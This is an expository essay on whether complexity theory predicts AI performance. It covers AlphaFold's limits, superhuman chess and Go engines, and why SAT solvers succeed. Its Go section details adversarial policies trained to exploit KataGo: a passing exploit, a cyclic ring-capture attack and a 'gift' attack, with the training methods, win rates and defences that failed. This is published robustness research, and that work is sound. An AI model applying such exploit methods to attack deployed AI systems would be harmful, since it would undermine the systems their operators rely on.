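A network could predict structures well by recognising patterns it had seen before, or it could have learned something like the energy function that real proteins obey. In 2022 James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov argued for the second possibility. They gave AlphaFold 2 a protein's sequence and a candidate structure, without any related sequences, and measured how confident the network was in the result. Ranking candidates by this confidence separated good from bad as well as or better than the best existing methods did. Roney and Ovchinnikov concluded that the network had learned an approximate energy function, and that it needed the related sequences mainly to search for the right region of the energy landscape. Jumper and colleagues had similarly suggested that the related sequences matter for finding the rough shape early on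 and much less for refining it.

Fold-switching proteins, which have two stable structures and move between them, provide evidence against the network having learned the energies. If it had, it should identify both structures. Devlina Chakravarty and Lauren Porter tested AlphaFold 2 on 98 such proteins in 2022, and 94% of its predictions matched one known structure but not the other. The network still had moderate or high confidence in its predictions for 74% of the amino acids in the switching regions. In 2024 they and their colleagues generated more than 280,000 structures with several versions of AlphaFold 2 and 3, and found both folds for 35% of the fold-switchers that were probably in the training data. A similar effort found both folds for one of seven confirmed fold-switchers outside the training data. Chakravarty and colleagues attribute some of the successes to memorised structures.

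These results conflict less than they seem to. Most of Roney and Ovchinnikov's bad candidates were wrong shapes for a protein with a single native state, so a network that had learned what native proteins generally look like could reject them. For a fold-switching protein, it would have to compare two shapes that both look native and may differ only slightly in energy. The experiments support the view that AlphaFold learned the general features of well-folded proteins, and perhaps a crude energy function, but not one precise enough to rank a protein's alternative native shapes.

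AlphaFold also did not learn how proteins fold. In 2022, Carlos Outeiral and colleagues compared the intermediate structures from AlphaFold 2 and seven other programs with laboratory data on folding pathways. The intermediates contained a little information about the pathway, but they predicted it less well than a trivial classifier that used features such as chain length, and they did not correlate with measured folding rates. AlphaFold 2's 192 intermediate structures are steps in a calculation, and there is no good reason to treat them as a record of how a protein folds.

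### Where the predictions fail

AlphaFold 2's accuracy drops substantially when the alignment holds fewer than about 30 sequences, while going beyond 100 brings only small gains. When Jumper and colleagues repeated their CASP14 predictions without two large databases of sequences gathered from soil, seawater and other environments, the average GDT score fell by 6.1 points. Most proteins' scores hardly changed, but a few fell by more than 20 points.

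Antibodies are a related problem. An immune system makes new ones within weeks, so an antibody and its target have usually not had time to build up matching mutations. For drug-like molecules, the problem is a shortage of solved structures. In Jang and colleagues' tests, AlphaFold 3, ESMFold2 and Protenix all had success rates above 60% on the general set, but on cases with little similarity to known ones their rates were 29%, 28% and 21%. According to IRIB News, Iran's state broadcaster, which cites the journal *Nature*, a group of drug companies trained the open-source model OpenFold3 on more than 20,000 of their private structures, and it clearly outperformed models trained on public data.

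Intrinsically disordered proteins, which make up perhaps 30 to 40% of human proteins, function without settling into a single stable structure. Gopalan and Narayanan (2025), in *Hallucinations in AlphaFold 3 for Intrinsically Disordered Proteins*, ran AlphaFold 3 on 72 of them and counted an amino acid as ordered if its confidence score was above 70. The result disagreed with experiment for 32% of the amino acids. For 10%, the chain is known to take on structure in some conditions, so AlphaFold 3 may have predicted a shape that occurs in those conditions. Gopalan and Narayanan count the other 22% as hallucinations. They acknowledge that the cut-off of 70 is crude. But they chose proteins that are more than 75% disordered, so labelling every amino acid "disordered" would have agreed with experiment more often than AlphaFold 3's 68%.

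Changes in a protein's shape on binding are also difficult to predict. Jang and colleagues tested 69 receptors in their active state, in which one helix swings outwards. AlphaFold 3 placed both the bound molecule and the helix correctly in 49% of cases.

AlphaFold also does worse on large structures. *CryoAtlas* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares AlphaFold 3 with programs that build a structure from both the sequence and an electron microscope map. AlphaFold 3's accuracy fell sharply on long sequences, while length had only a minor effect on the other programs. Users can compensate by generating many candidates, but then they have to choose one. At CASP16, a University of Missouri group generated between 712 and 78,410 candidates for each complex. *PSBench* (Neupane, Liu and Cheng, 2025) reports that AlphaFold's own confidence scores often fail to rank the good candidates first when these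 are rare. Users can't quickly check a predicted complex the way they can check a proposed solution to a problem in NP, so confirming one requires the experiment that the prediction was meant to replace.

NP-hardness would have been a poor guide to which structures AlphaFold could predict. The theorem about HP chains still stands, but anyone using it as a forecast would have expected programs to keep failing on single chains, which they now predict much better than complexes. It would not have identified the hard cases either. AlphaFold fails on disordered proteins and fold-switchers because they have no single right structure, and on antibodies and new drug molecules because the data contain too few similar examples. The size of the search itself might matter only for large assemblies, where AlphaFold also fails, but nobody has shown that it is the cause. Counting a protein's known relatives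 would have been a better way to guess whether AlphaFold 2 would predict its structure correctly.

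## Superhuman chess and Go without perfect play

The theorems about chess and Go are stronger than the ones about protein folding, because they don't depend on P being different from NP. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that chess on an n-by-n board is EXPTIME-complete, and in 1983 J. M. Robson proved the same for Go under the Japanese ko rule. So there is no polynomial-time method for perfect play on n-by-n boards in either game. Yet computers have beaten the best human chess players since 1997 and the best Go players since 2016.

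Chess and Go programs became superhuman without playing perfectly, so an opponent who studies how a program plays may still find mistakes to exploit. The strongest Go programs easily beat every human in a normal game, but in 2023 researchers reported a program that beat one of them in 97% of games, even though the winning program loses to amateurs.

### Boards of every size

Complexity theory deals with problems whose instances can be arbitrarily large, but chess is played on a board of fixed size. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein therefore generalized chess to n-by-n boards, with one king per side and more of the other pieces as the board grows. The problem is to decide whether White can force a win from a given position on one of these boards.

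Showing that the problem lies in EXPTIME is easy. Each square is empty or holds one of twelve kinds of piece, so a board has at most 13^(n²) arrangements, and either player may have the move. A program can list all these positions, mark those in which White has just given checkmate, and work backwards. It marks a position with White to move if at least one move leads to a marked position, and a position with Black to move if Black has a legal move and every legal move leads to a marked position. Once a pass through the list marks nothing new, White cannot force a win from any unmarked position. The procedure takes time exponential in a polynomial of n.

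Fraenkel and Lichtenstein showed that the problem is as hard as anything in EXPTIME by starting from a game on a logical formula, like the one between Ann and Bob described earlier, except that the players can keep changing the variables. They designed chess positions in which the players' sensible moves reproduce that game, and Robson did something similar for Go. Both proofs need games that can last for exponentially many moves. If every game had to end within a polynomial number of moves, a program could explore one line of play at a time and reuse its memory, and the problem would lie in PSPACE. The chess proof therefore leaves out the rule that allows a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. In Go, the Japanese ko rule forbids only the immediate repetition of a position, so longer cycles are possible. Some other versions of Go forbid every repetition, and the exact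 complexity of the game under those rules is unknown.

The theorems set no bound for the ordinary boards, since a finite table could hold every answer, but that table would be far too large to build. A Go board has 361 points, each empty, black or white, so there are 3³⁶¹, or about 10¹⁷², possible arrangements. Roughly one in a hundred is legal, which leaves about 10¹⁷⁰ positions, the figure given in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). John Tromp, who calculated the exact number for Go, estimates that chess has about 5 × 10⁴⁴ legal positions. A computer that examined 10¹⁸ positions a second would need about 10¹⁹ years for chess, a billion times the age of the universe, and more than 10¹⁴⁴ years for Go.

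### Solving a game

Proving that White can at least draw requires a single good move for White at each turn and every possible reply by Black, rather than the whole table. If each player always has ten moves and the game lasts twenty turns, ten for each side, the full tree has 10²⁰ lines of play, but a proof for one side needs only 10¹⁰ of them. Finding those lines is the difficult part, and good heuristics help a great deal.

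Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues solved checkers in 2007. The game has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions. They worked backwards from the end to build a database of all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces, then searched forwards from the opening until every line they needed had reached the database. The forward search examined only about 10¹⁴ positions. They proved that checkers is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. Schaeffer's program Chinook had won the man-machine world title in 1994, thirteen years before this proof.

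In a 2023 preprint, Hiroki Takizawa claimed that Othello, which has about 10²⁸ positions, is also a draw. He used a modified version of an existing Othello program to evaluate many positions from the middle of the game. The result depends on the code being correct, so it needs independent checking.

For chess, researchers have complete tables for every position with seven or fewer pieces. Exact results in Go are even more limited. Husna and Müller (2024) note that exact solvers exist only for small boards and for endgame puzzles with special structure. They compared the program KataGo with one such solver, which can solve puzzles with solutions longer than 60 moves. The solver identifies the stones and territory that are already safe, splits the rest of the board into independent fights, and analyses each one separately. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone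 Based Solvers* (Shih, Wu and colleagues, 2025) addresses another restricted question, whether a particular group of stones can survive. Its solvers save work by identifying the part of the board that can affect the answer. All of these methods depend on most of the board being irrelevant, which is seldom true in the middle of a game.

### How AlphaZero chooses a move

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined up to 200 million positions a second and scored them with a formula that experts had largely written by hand. This approach failed for Go because a player has about 250 possible moves at each turn and nobody could write a good scoring formula. Go programs instead estimated the value of a position by playing random games from it to the end. This method took them to amateur level, where they stalled.

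DeepMind's AlphaGo replaced much of this guesswork with neural networks trained on 30 million positions from games between human experts, and then on games against itself. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, lists AlphaGo's victories over the European champion Fan Hui in 2015, Lee Sedol in 2016 and Ke Jie in 2017. Lee, one of the best players in the world, won one of their five games. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero trained without the human games, and AlphaZero then used almost the same method for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi.

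AlphaZero has one network with two outputs for any position. The *policy* gives each legal move a probability, as a first guess at which moves deserve attention. The *value* estimates the chance of winning. To choose a move, the program runs many simulations. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 for each move it played. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows promising moves until it reaches a position the search hasn't visited before. The network evaluates that position, and the program uses the result to update the running average of every move on the way there.

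At each step of a simulation, the program takes the move a with the largest value of

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average result of the simulations that have gone through the move so far, P(a) is the probability that the policy gave it, N(a) is the number of visits to it, and N is the number of visits to all the moves together. The constant c sets how much the program explores. Suppose c is 1 and a position has three moves, with 100 visits so far:

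| Move | Policy P | Visits | Average result Q | Exploration term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 74 | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.63 |
| B | 0.30 | 21 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| C | 0.10 | 5 | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.62 |

The next simulation goes to B, although A has the better average, because the program has tried B less often. If deeper simulations then raised C's average to 0.60, its total would exceed 0.7 and most of the following simulations would go to C. When the simulations end, the program plays the move with the most visits, which is A in the table.

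AlphaZero's network starts with random settings and learns from games the program plays against itself. After each game, training adjusts the value output towards the actual result and the policy output towards the share of search visits each move received. In the example, the policy gave the three moves 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and training would push these towards 0.74, 0.21 and 0.05. The next search starts from better guesses and produces a better target. For chess, AlphaZero played about 44 million of these games in nine hours, on thousands of specialised chips.

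In a 1,000-game match that DeepMind published in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 games against the chess program Stockfish, lost 6 and drew the rest. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, against Stockfish's 60 million. The match shows how much good judgment can reduce the need for search, but the method doesn't guarantee perfect play, because it examines a tiny fraction of the possible continuations and relies on the network's evaluation where it stops.

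### How far the best programs are from perfect

Stockfish's developers have since added a small neural network. According to Stockfish's release notes, they train it on hundreds of billions of positions scored by a network from Leela, an open-source program that uses AlphaZero's method.

The notes also contain a proof that the program is imperfect. Developers usually test a new version against the old one in pairs of games that start from the same opening, with the versions swapping colours. A perfect player never loses a pair. If the opening is a win for White, it wins with White and so takes at least half of the points. If the opening is a draw, it gets at least a draw from each side. Stockfish 19 won more than three times as many pairs as it lost against Stockfish 18, so both versions lost some pairs and neither plays perfectly, at least within the time limits of the tests. Stockfish 19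 gained up to 44 Elo points, which corresponds to an expected score of about 56% against Stockfish 18. Stockfish 18 had gained up to 46 points over Stockfish 17, so there is little sign that improvement is slowing.

Testers of chess programs generally pick lopsided openings, because the best programs draw almost every game from the normal starting position. Those draws suggest that chess is a draw with perfect play and that the programs seldom make a losing mistake in games from that position, but nobody has proved either.

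The strongest Go program that anyone can download is KataGo, which David Wu released in 2019. It follows AlphaZero's method with several additions, such as training the network to predict who will own each point at the end. Human experts noticed weaknesses in KataGo early on. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* describes problem 120 of the classical Japanese collection Igo Hatsuyoron, which Go programs, including an earlier version of KataGo, almost completely failed at. Its unusual shapes hide the key moves, and the fights need such precision that the programs' general knowledge doesn't help.

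In July 2026 KataGo played a three-game match in Seoul against Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human. Shin began each game with two extra stones, an advantage that Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* puts at roughly 18 points. He lost the first game after making a mistake when his estimated chance of winning was above 99%, then won the next two by 4.5 and 11.5 points. Before the match he had put his chances at about 10%, according to Chosun Online's *AIに勝った「人間の囲碁」* (2026), which adds that the AlphaGo of 2016 would need three extra stones to play today's KataGo on level terms. In IBTimes Australia's *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*, Shin says that beating AI in an even game is currently impossible. Some analysts had thought a human might need six stones, as The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports, so the gap between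 the best human and KataGo looks smaller than they had believed. Three games are too few to measure that gap, and Shin said he couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones.

Shin also remarked that KataGo doesn't take desperate risks when it is behind. This is probably a result of its training. In self-play it faces an opponent as strong as itself, which would avoid a trap that would fool a human, so setting the trap has little value. A perfect player could have the same fault, because every move in a lost position loses against best play, and perfect play gives no reason to prefer the move a human is most likely to answer badly.

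### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

A player that always makes the best move has no weakness to exploit. Idealised versions of self-play provably converge to such play, so one might expect a very strong self-trained program to be hard to exploit too. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* by training a program, called an adversary, solely to beat KataGo.

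The adversary plays by the normal rules. It has no access to KataGo's weights, but during its search it can run KataGo's network on any position and use the output. In ordinary self-play, a program's search predicts the opponent's moves with the program's own policy. The adversary's search predicts them with KataGo's policy, so it looks for lines that work against KataGo in particular. The adversary's network started out random and would have lost every game to a strong opponent and learned slowly, so Wang and colleagues first trained it against early, weak versions of KataGo. As it improved, they moved on to later versions, and then let KataGo search more.

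The first adversary exploited the scoring by getting KataGo to pass when passing lost the game. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, though it was trained with only 0.13% as much computation as KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

They trained another adversary against the corrected program, and this one exploited a weakness in its play on the board. In Go, a connected group of stones is captured and removed when the opponent has filled all its *liberties*, the empty points next to it. In the attack described on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary forms a small group, KataGo surrounds it with a ring of stones, and the adversary then surrounds the ring. KataGo has many chances to save the ring and doesn't take them. It typically estimates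 its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

This *cyclic adversary* won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 simulations a move, a setting at which Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. KataGo's loss rate fell only slowly as it searched more. With a million simulations a move it lost 82% of 50 games, and with ten million, which takes over an hour a move on high-end consumer hardware, it lost 72% of 50. Search can't easily correct the error because every simulation ends with an evaluation by the same network, which scores the doomed ring as safe until a simulation reaches the capture.

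The adversary is a poor Go player that loses to human amateurs, so its wins over KataGo don't mean that it is a stronger program overall. Training it took about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues count a strategy as an attack only if it plays poorly in general, because this shows that it wins by exploiting a specific weakness. The result also contradicts an argument that games like Go become more consistent as skill rises, so that a player who beats a strong opponent will also beat a weaker one.

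Humans can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically any opponent. Other people have since used the same attack against the programs ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai. The adversary itself won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, because it had trained to predict KataGo's moves.

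### Attempts to remove the weakness

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a version that used only 32 simulations a move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved KataGo. Using a slightly different form of the same attack, it won 47% of 400 games when KataGo used 4,096 simulations a move.

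Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, an overlapping team, tested this defence on later versions and added two more. In one, they alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo against it, for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced the type of network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, and Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local way of judging whether a group is safe that fails on large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program from scratch with a *transformer*, which can relate distant points directly. They estimate that it plays at the level of top humans when it searches enough. New adversaries beat all three defended programs:

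| Defended program | New adversary | Simulations a move for the defended program | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | cyclic, the last of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
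| KataGo after nine rounds | cyclic, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer program | cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The "gift" adversary exploits a different weakness. KataGo needlessly gives the adversary two stones, apparently to take one back, but a rule against repeating positions forbids the recapture. Training this adversary took only 6% of the computing used to train its victim.

The defences did make attacks harder. For example, the separately trained adversary almost always lost once the defended program searched 4,096 positions a move. Defending against a fixed attack took little computing, but training the attackers in the nine rounds took 18 times as much as training the defender. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest that finding attacks with less computing could give KataGo enough examples to close the gap. They also propose training against a varied population of opponents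 instead of copies of the same program. But KataGo had to learn the defence again for each variant of the cyclic attack, even though to a human the variants differ only in unimportant ways, such as the size of the ring or the shape of the stones inside it.

KataGo's developers released transformer networks in the summer of 2026, and AI Sensei, a company that sells game analysis, reports that they play much better and misread complicated fights less often. The new networks may still have the cyclic weakness, since the transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained had it too. Their result leaves self-play as the likeliest cause, because a program that trains only against itself sees few large rings. The gap between ordinary strength and resistance to attack also appears outside Go. Textbooks such as *Learning to Play* rate programs by their results against one another, but in *Unsound Search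 with Policy and Value Networks* (2026), a study of a card game, agents that were closely matched head to head were 28 points apart against an opponent trained to exploit them.

The weak spot that Wang and colleagues found in KataGo involves an easy task, counting the liberties of a ring of stones. Tseng and colleagues note that people can teach novices to defend against the attack, and even a mediocre player who had seen a few such rings would avoid the mistake. Wang and colleagues write that KataGo had to have weak spots somewhere, since optimal play is intractable in a game as complex as Go. That is a fair inference, but it doesn't explain this one. Anyone who had looked for KataGo's failures where the search is hardest would have missed it, and it went unnoticed for more than three years while professionals and amateurs used the program every day.

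## SAT solvers on industrial problems

SAT solvers are programs that look for values that make a logical formula true. A Go program can misjudge a position and give no sign of it, but a SAT solver's answers can be checked. Anyone can plug in the values of a solution, and when a solver reports that no solution exists, it can write out a proof for a separate program to check. However, a solver may not finish. In the worst case, even PPSZ, the method with the best kind of guarantee, would need millions of years for 200 variables. Yet SAT solvers routinely handle industrial formulas with millions of variables and clauses (Zulkoski, Martins and colleagues, 2017, *Relating Complexity-theoretic Parameters with SAT Solver Performance*). Researchers can say precisely how these programs work and prove where some of them must fail, but they can't fully explain why the programs do so well.

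### Circuits, programs and plans as formulas

Suppose an engineer rearranges a circuit to make it smaller and wants proof that it still computes the same outputs. The encoding has one variable for each wire. An AND gate with inputs x and y and output g becomes three clauses:

(¬g ∨ x) ∧ (¬g ∨ y) ∧ (g ∨ ¬x ∨ ¬y)

An AND gate with inputs x and y and output g can be written as three clauses, "not g or x", "not g or y", and "g or not x or not y", which all hold exactly when g has the value of "x and y". To check a redesigned circuit against the old one, an engineer encodes both with the same input variables and adds clauses that require at least one output to differ. Any solution gives an input on which the two circuits disagree, which reveals a bug. If the formula has no solution, the circuits are equivalent.

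In software verification, the formula's variables represent the bits in a program's memory at each step, and the formula has a solution if some run of limited length reaches an error. Microsoft's testing tool SAGE produces formulas whose solutions are inputs that send a program down a chosen path. Planning formulas have a variable for each action at each time step, and clauses that encode what each action requires and changes. The encoding fixes the length of the plan in advance, and without such a limit this kind of planning is PSPACE-complete.

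The formulas vary enormously in size. *Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models* (Sun, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses one test set, on the safety of a hash table (a common data structure), that averages 11.7 million variables and 53.6 million clauses. Another, from industrial circuit equivalence checking, averages 1,822 variables. Size is a poor guide to difficulty. Zulkoski and colleagues note that many of the "crafted" formulas in competitions, which encode mathematical puzzles, are much smaller than the industrial ones but very hard for solvers.

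### Conflict-driven clause learning by hand

Nearly all solvers for industrial formulas use conflict-driven clause learning, or CDCL, which dates from the mid-1990s. Six clauses are enough to see how it works:

1. ¬a ∨ ¬c ∨ d
2. ¬c ∨ e
3. ¬d ∨ ¬e
4. c ∨ f
5. ¬a ∨ c ∨ ¬f
6. a ∨ b

The solver starts with a *decision*, which is a guess. Suppose it sets a, then b, then c to true. Clause 2 now holds only if e is true, and clause 1 only if d is true, so the solver sets both to true, a step called *unit propagation*. But clause 3 is false when d and e are both true, so the solver has reached a *conflict*.

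A plain backtracking search would now try c as false. CDCL first traces the conflict back to its causes. It starts from the false clause, ¬d ∨ ¬e, and combines it with clause 2, which forced the value of e. Together they imply ¬c ∨ ¬d. Combining this with clause 1, which forced the value of d, gives ¬a ∨ ¬c. The solver stops there because c is the only variable in the clause that got its value at or after the latest decision. It adds ¬a ∨ ¬c to the formula as a *learned clause*.

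The learned clause doesn't contain b, so the guess about b had nothing to do with the conflict. The solver therefore *backjumps* to the point just after it set a to true, dropping its guesses about b and c. The learned clause now forces c to be false, and clause 4 forces f to be true, which makes clause 5 false. Combining clauses 5 and 4 gives ¬a ∨ c, and combining that with the learned clause gives ¬a. This result doesn't depend on any guess, so the solver permanently sets a to false. Clause 6 then forces b to be true. If the solver next sets c to true, then e must be true and d false, and all six clauses hold.

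The run had two conflicts. Plain backtracking would have had four, because it would have repeated both with b false. If the solver had guessed 20 irrelevant variables between a and c, plain backtracking could have had about two million conflicts before undoing its guess for a, while CDCL would still have had two.

### Branching scores, restarts and preprocessing

The order of the guesses matters a great deal. If the solver had started by setting c to true, unit propagation would have made e true, d false, a false and b true, solving the formula without a conflict. Solvers can't know the best order, so they keep a score for each variable, which rises when the variable plays a part in a conflict and fades over time. They guess the variables with the highest scores first, which keeps the search focused on those involved in recent conflicts.

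Solvers also *restart* often, dropping all their current guesses but keeping the scores and many of the learned clauses. Zulkoski and colleagues compared three restart policies on 2,145 formulas from SAGE. Without restarts, the solver took 18.1 seconds and 256,000 conflicts on average. A standard schedule took 8.6 seconds and 133,000 conflicts, and restarting after every conflict took 6.1 seconds and 50,000 conflicts. The researchers don't expect the same ranking on other kinds of formulas.

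*Preprocessing* simplifies a formula before the search starts. In the example, only clauses 4 and 5 contain f. Together they imply ¬a ∨ c, so the solver can replace both with that clause and work out f at the end. Eliminating variables this way often makes a large formula much smaller, but it can also slow the solver down. Sun and colleagues studied Kissat, a leading open-source solver by Armin Biere and others, on a family of generated formulas called Zamkeller. Automatically tuning Kissat's settings made it much faster on these formulas, and most of the gain came from switching off two preprocessing steps.

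These techniques affect how long the solver takes, not whether its answer is correct. They are heuristics, and a setting that speeds up the solver on one family of formulas may slow it down on another.

### Pigeons, holes and symmetry

The step that produced the learned clauses, *resolution*, combines a clause that contains v with one that contains ¬v into a new clause with all their other entries. If a formula has no solution, the clauses that CDCL learns amount to a resolution proof that ends in a contradiction. For example, if clause 6 were just "a", the formula above would have no solution, and five resolution steps would prove it. Mull, Fremont and Seshia (2016) explain in *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure* that a CDCL solver can't finish in fewer steps than the shortest resolution proof has, however well it chooses its guesses and times its restarts. A lower bound on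 the length of proofs is therefore a lower bound on the running time of every solver of this kind, whether or not P equals NP.

Armin Haken proved the first exponential lower bound for general resolution in 1985, using formulas based on the pigeonhole principle. Each formula has n + 1 pigeons and n holes, with a variable for each pairing of a pigeon and a hole. The clauses require every pigeon to have a hole and forbid any two pigeons from sharing one. With 10 holes, the formula has 110 variables and 561 clauses. It obviously has no solution, because there are more pigeons than holes, but resolution has no direct way to count, and the length of the shortest resolution proof grows exponentially with n. Such formulas also turn up in industry. A compiler that has to keep eleven values at once in ten processor registers faces the pigeonhole problem with ten holes.

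In 1987 Alasdair Urquhart proved a similar bound for certain systems of odd-or-even conditions, which elimination solves quickly.

Even when a formula has a short resolution proof, a solver may not find one quickly. A CDCL solver can reproduce any resolution proof with at most a polynomial increase in length if it makes the right guesses and restarts often enough. But Albert Atserias and Moritz Müller proved in 2019 that it is NP-hard to find a resolution proof even roughly as short as the shortest one.

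*Symmetry breaking* avoids Haken's bound. The holes are interchangeable, so if there is a solution, there is one with pigeon 1 in hole 1, and the solver can add that as a clause. The remaining holes are still interchangeable, so it can also put pigeon 2 in hole 2, and so on. After n such clauses every hole is full, and unit propagation derives a contradiction because no hole is left for the last pigeon.

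Resolution can also derive these clauses, since a formula with no solutions implies every clause, but it needs many steps. By symmetry, a short derivation of "pigeon 1 in hole 1" would give an equally short one of "pigeon 2 in hole 1". Two pigeons can't share a hole, so together these would give a short proof that the formula has no solution, and Haken showed that no such proof exists for large n. Adding the clauses directly is safe because it never removes every solution of a formula that has one, and Haken's theorem doesn't limit a solver that does this. In *Satsuma*, Anders, Brenner and Rattan (2026) describe a program that detects several kinds of symmetry and adds suitable clauses. They found that it made Kissat faster on formulas from the previous year's SAT competition. The method doesn't help if a formula has no symmetry, and a few irregular extra conditions can be enough to destroy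 the symmetry.

The theorem about pigeonhole formulas is a much better guide to how solvers behave than NP-hardness is. It identifies a family of formulas on which a particular method fails, and solvers without extra rules do fail on them. Developers can also use the theorem to see what kind of rule to add.

### Why industrial formulas are easier

Researchers have looked for a common property that makes industrial formulas easy to solve. Many candidates are properties of a network that represents the formula, with a dot for each variable and a line between any two variables that appear in the same clause. If the network falls into groups with many lines inside them and few between them, the formula has *community structure*. The usual measure, *modularity*, is the share of lines inside the groups minus the share expected if the lines were placed at random. Other real-world networks with clear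 communities typically score between 0.3 and 0.7.

*Community Structure in Industrial SAT Instances* (Ansótegui, Bonet and colleagues, 2016) reports high modularity in most industrial formulas and very low modularity in random ones. In Zulkoski and colleagues' data, modularity averages 0.75 for industrial competition formulas and 0.14 for random ones. Ansótegui and colleagues also found that learned clauses usually connect variables from different communities, so the solver gradually breaks up the structure that is supposed to help it. This is evidence against the idea that solvers deal with one community at a time.

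Another possible explanation for solvers' speed is the *backdoor*, a set of variables that, once set correctly, leaves a formula unit propagation can solve alone. In the six-clause example, c by itself is a backdoor. Zulkoski and colleagues cite work that found backdoors of around 1% of the variables in many industrial formulas with solutions, compared with roughly half in random formulas. But 1% of a million variables is 10,000, far too many to try every setting. A small backdoor explains a solver's speed only if something also leads the solver to the right variables and values.

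*Treewidth* measures how far a network is from being a tree. Some SAT algorithms have running times that are exponential only in the treewidth, so formulas with small treewidth are easy for them. CDCL is not one of these algorithms, and Mull and colleagues point to evidence that its speed doesn't follow treewidth.

Zulkoski and colleagues tested these ideas together on about 7,000 formulas from past competitions. They timed the solver MapleCOMSPS, a 2016 competition winner, on each formula and fitted statistical models to predict the logarithm of that time. The table gives each model's adjusted R², roughly the share of the variation it accounts for. The table's backdoors are a kind that allows for clause learning and restarts.

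| Features in the model | Industrial | Crafted | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers of variables and clauses | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.84 |
| The same, with communities | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.86 |
| The same, with treewidth | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.91 |
| The same, with backdoors | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| Best combination of five features | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.93 |

The high values for SAGE are less impressive than they look, because formula size alone gives 0.84. These formulas all come from one tool, and the longer ones take longer to solve. For the mixed industrial formulas, even the best combination of features leaves about 70% of the variation unexplained. The true share is probably higher, since Zulkoski and colleagues tried every set of five features and reported the best. The rows also cover different formulas, because the features are often harder to compute than the formula is to solve. The researchers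 could estimate a backdoor for only 420 of the 1,238 industrial formulas.

Community structure also fails in theory as an explanation for why industrial formulas are easy, because Mull and colleagues proved that SAT is still NP-hard on formulas with excellent community structure. Their proof starts with any formula, adds a new variable x, and adds the clause x ∨ y ∨ z for every pair of old variables y and z. Setting x to true satisfies all the new clauses, so the new formula has a solution exactly when the old one did. Every pair of variables now shares a clause, so they are all linked in the graph that connects variables appearing together. Making 100 copies of the new formula, each with its own variables, produces a graph of 100 separate dense clusters with a modularity of at least 0.99, but solving the combined formula still means solving the original one.

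Mull and colleagues studied random formulas from a model designed to resemble industrial ones. The model divides the variables into communities and puts each clause either inside one community or across several. They proved that if the number of communities grows more slowly than the tenth root of the number of variables, nearly all the unsatisfiable formulas from this model need exponentially long resolution proofs, even when their modularity is high. Ignoring constants, that allows about four communities for a million variables, far fewer than real formulas of that size usually have. In their experiments, the hardness persisted with many more communities, but the proof does not cover those cases. The theorem still shows that high modularity is not sufficient to make a formula easy for CDCL.

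Vijay Ganesh and Moshe Vardi reviewed this work in a 2020 survey and concluded that nobody yet has a satisfactory explanation of why the solvers are so effective. Mull and colleagues think different kinds of industrial formula are probably easy for different reasons, so there may be no single explanation.

### The 2026 competition

Solver developers have compared their programs in a regular competition since 2002. According to SAT Competition (2026), solvers now routinely handle many problems that seemed out of reach a decade ago. Some prominent researchers have claimed instead that SAT solving has had no major breakthrough in close to two decades. To answer them, Biere ran the winners of competitions since 1992 on the same hardware, so that faster computers couldn't account for the differences. He concluded that the solvers themselves keep getting faster. His own work accounts for part of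 this, as many winners build on his open-source solvers, which earned him a special award from the competition in July 2026, according to University of Freiburg's *FLoC 2026 Olympics Medals* (2026).

The results for 2026 come from SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a post by a research group at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology that wrote the winning parallel solver:

| Track | Winner | Time limit per formula | Formulas solved |
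|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Kissat with Satsuma | 5,000 seconds | 276 |
| Parallel, 32 cores | Mallob | 1,000 seconds | 300 |
| Cloud, 800 cores | Mallob | 200 seconds | 301 |

Mallob was the only qualified entrant in the cloud track. Both winning programs used Satsuma, so the state of the art now includes the rule that makes the pigeonhole formulas tractable. Mallob's basic design is simple. *MallobSat scores 1st in SAT Competition* (SAtRes, 2025) describes the previous year's version as many nearly identical copies of a CDCL solver that run in parallel and share the clauses they learn.

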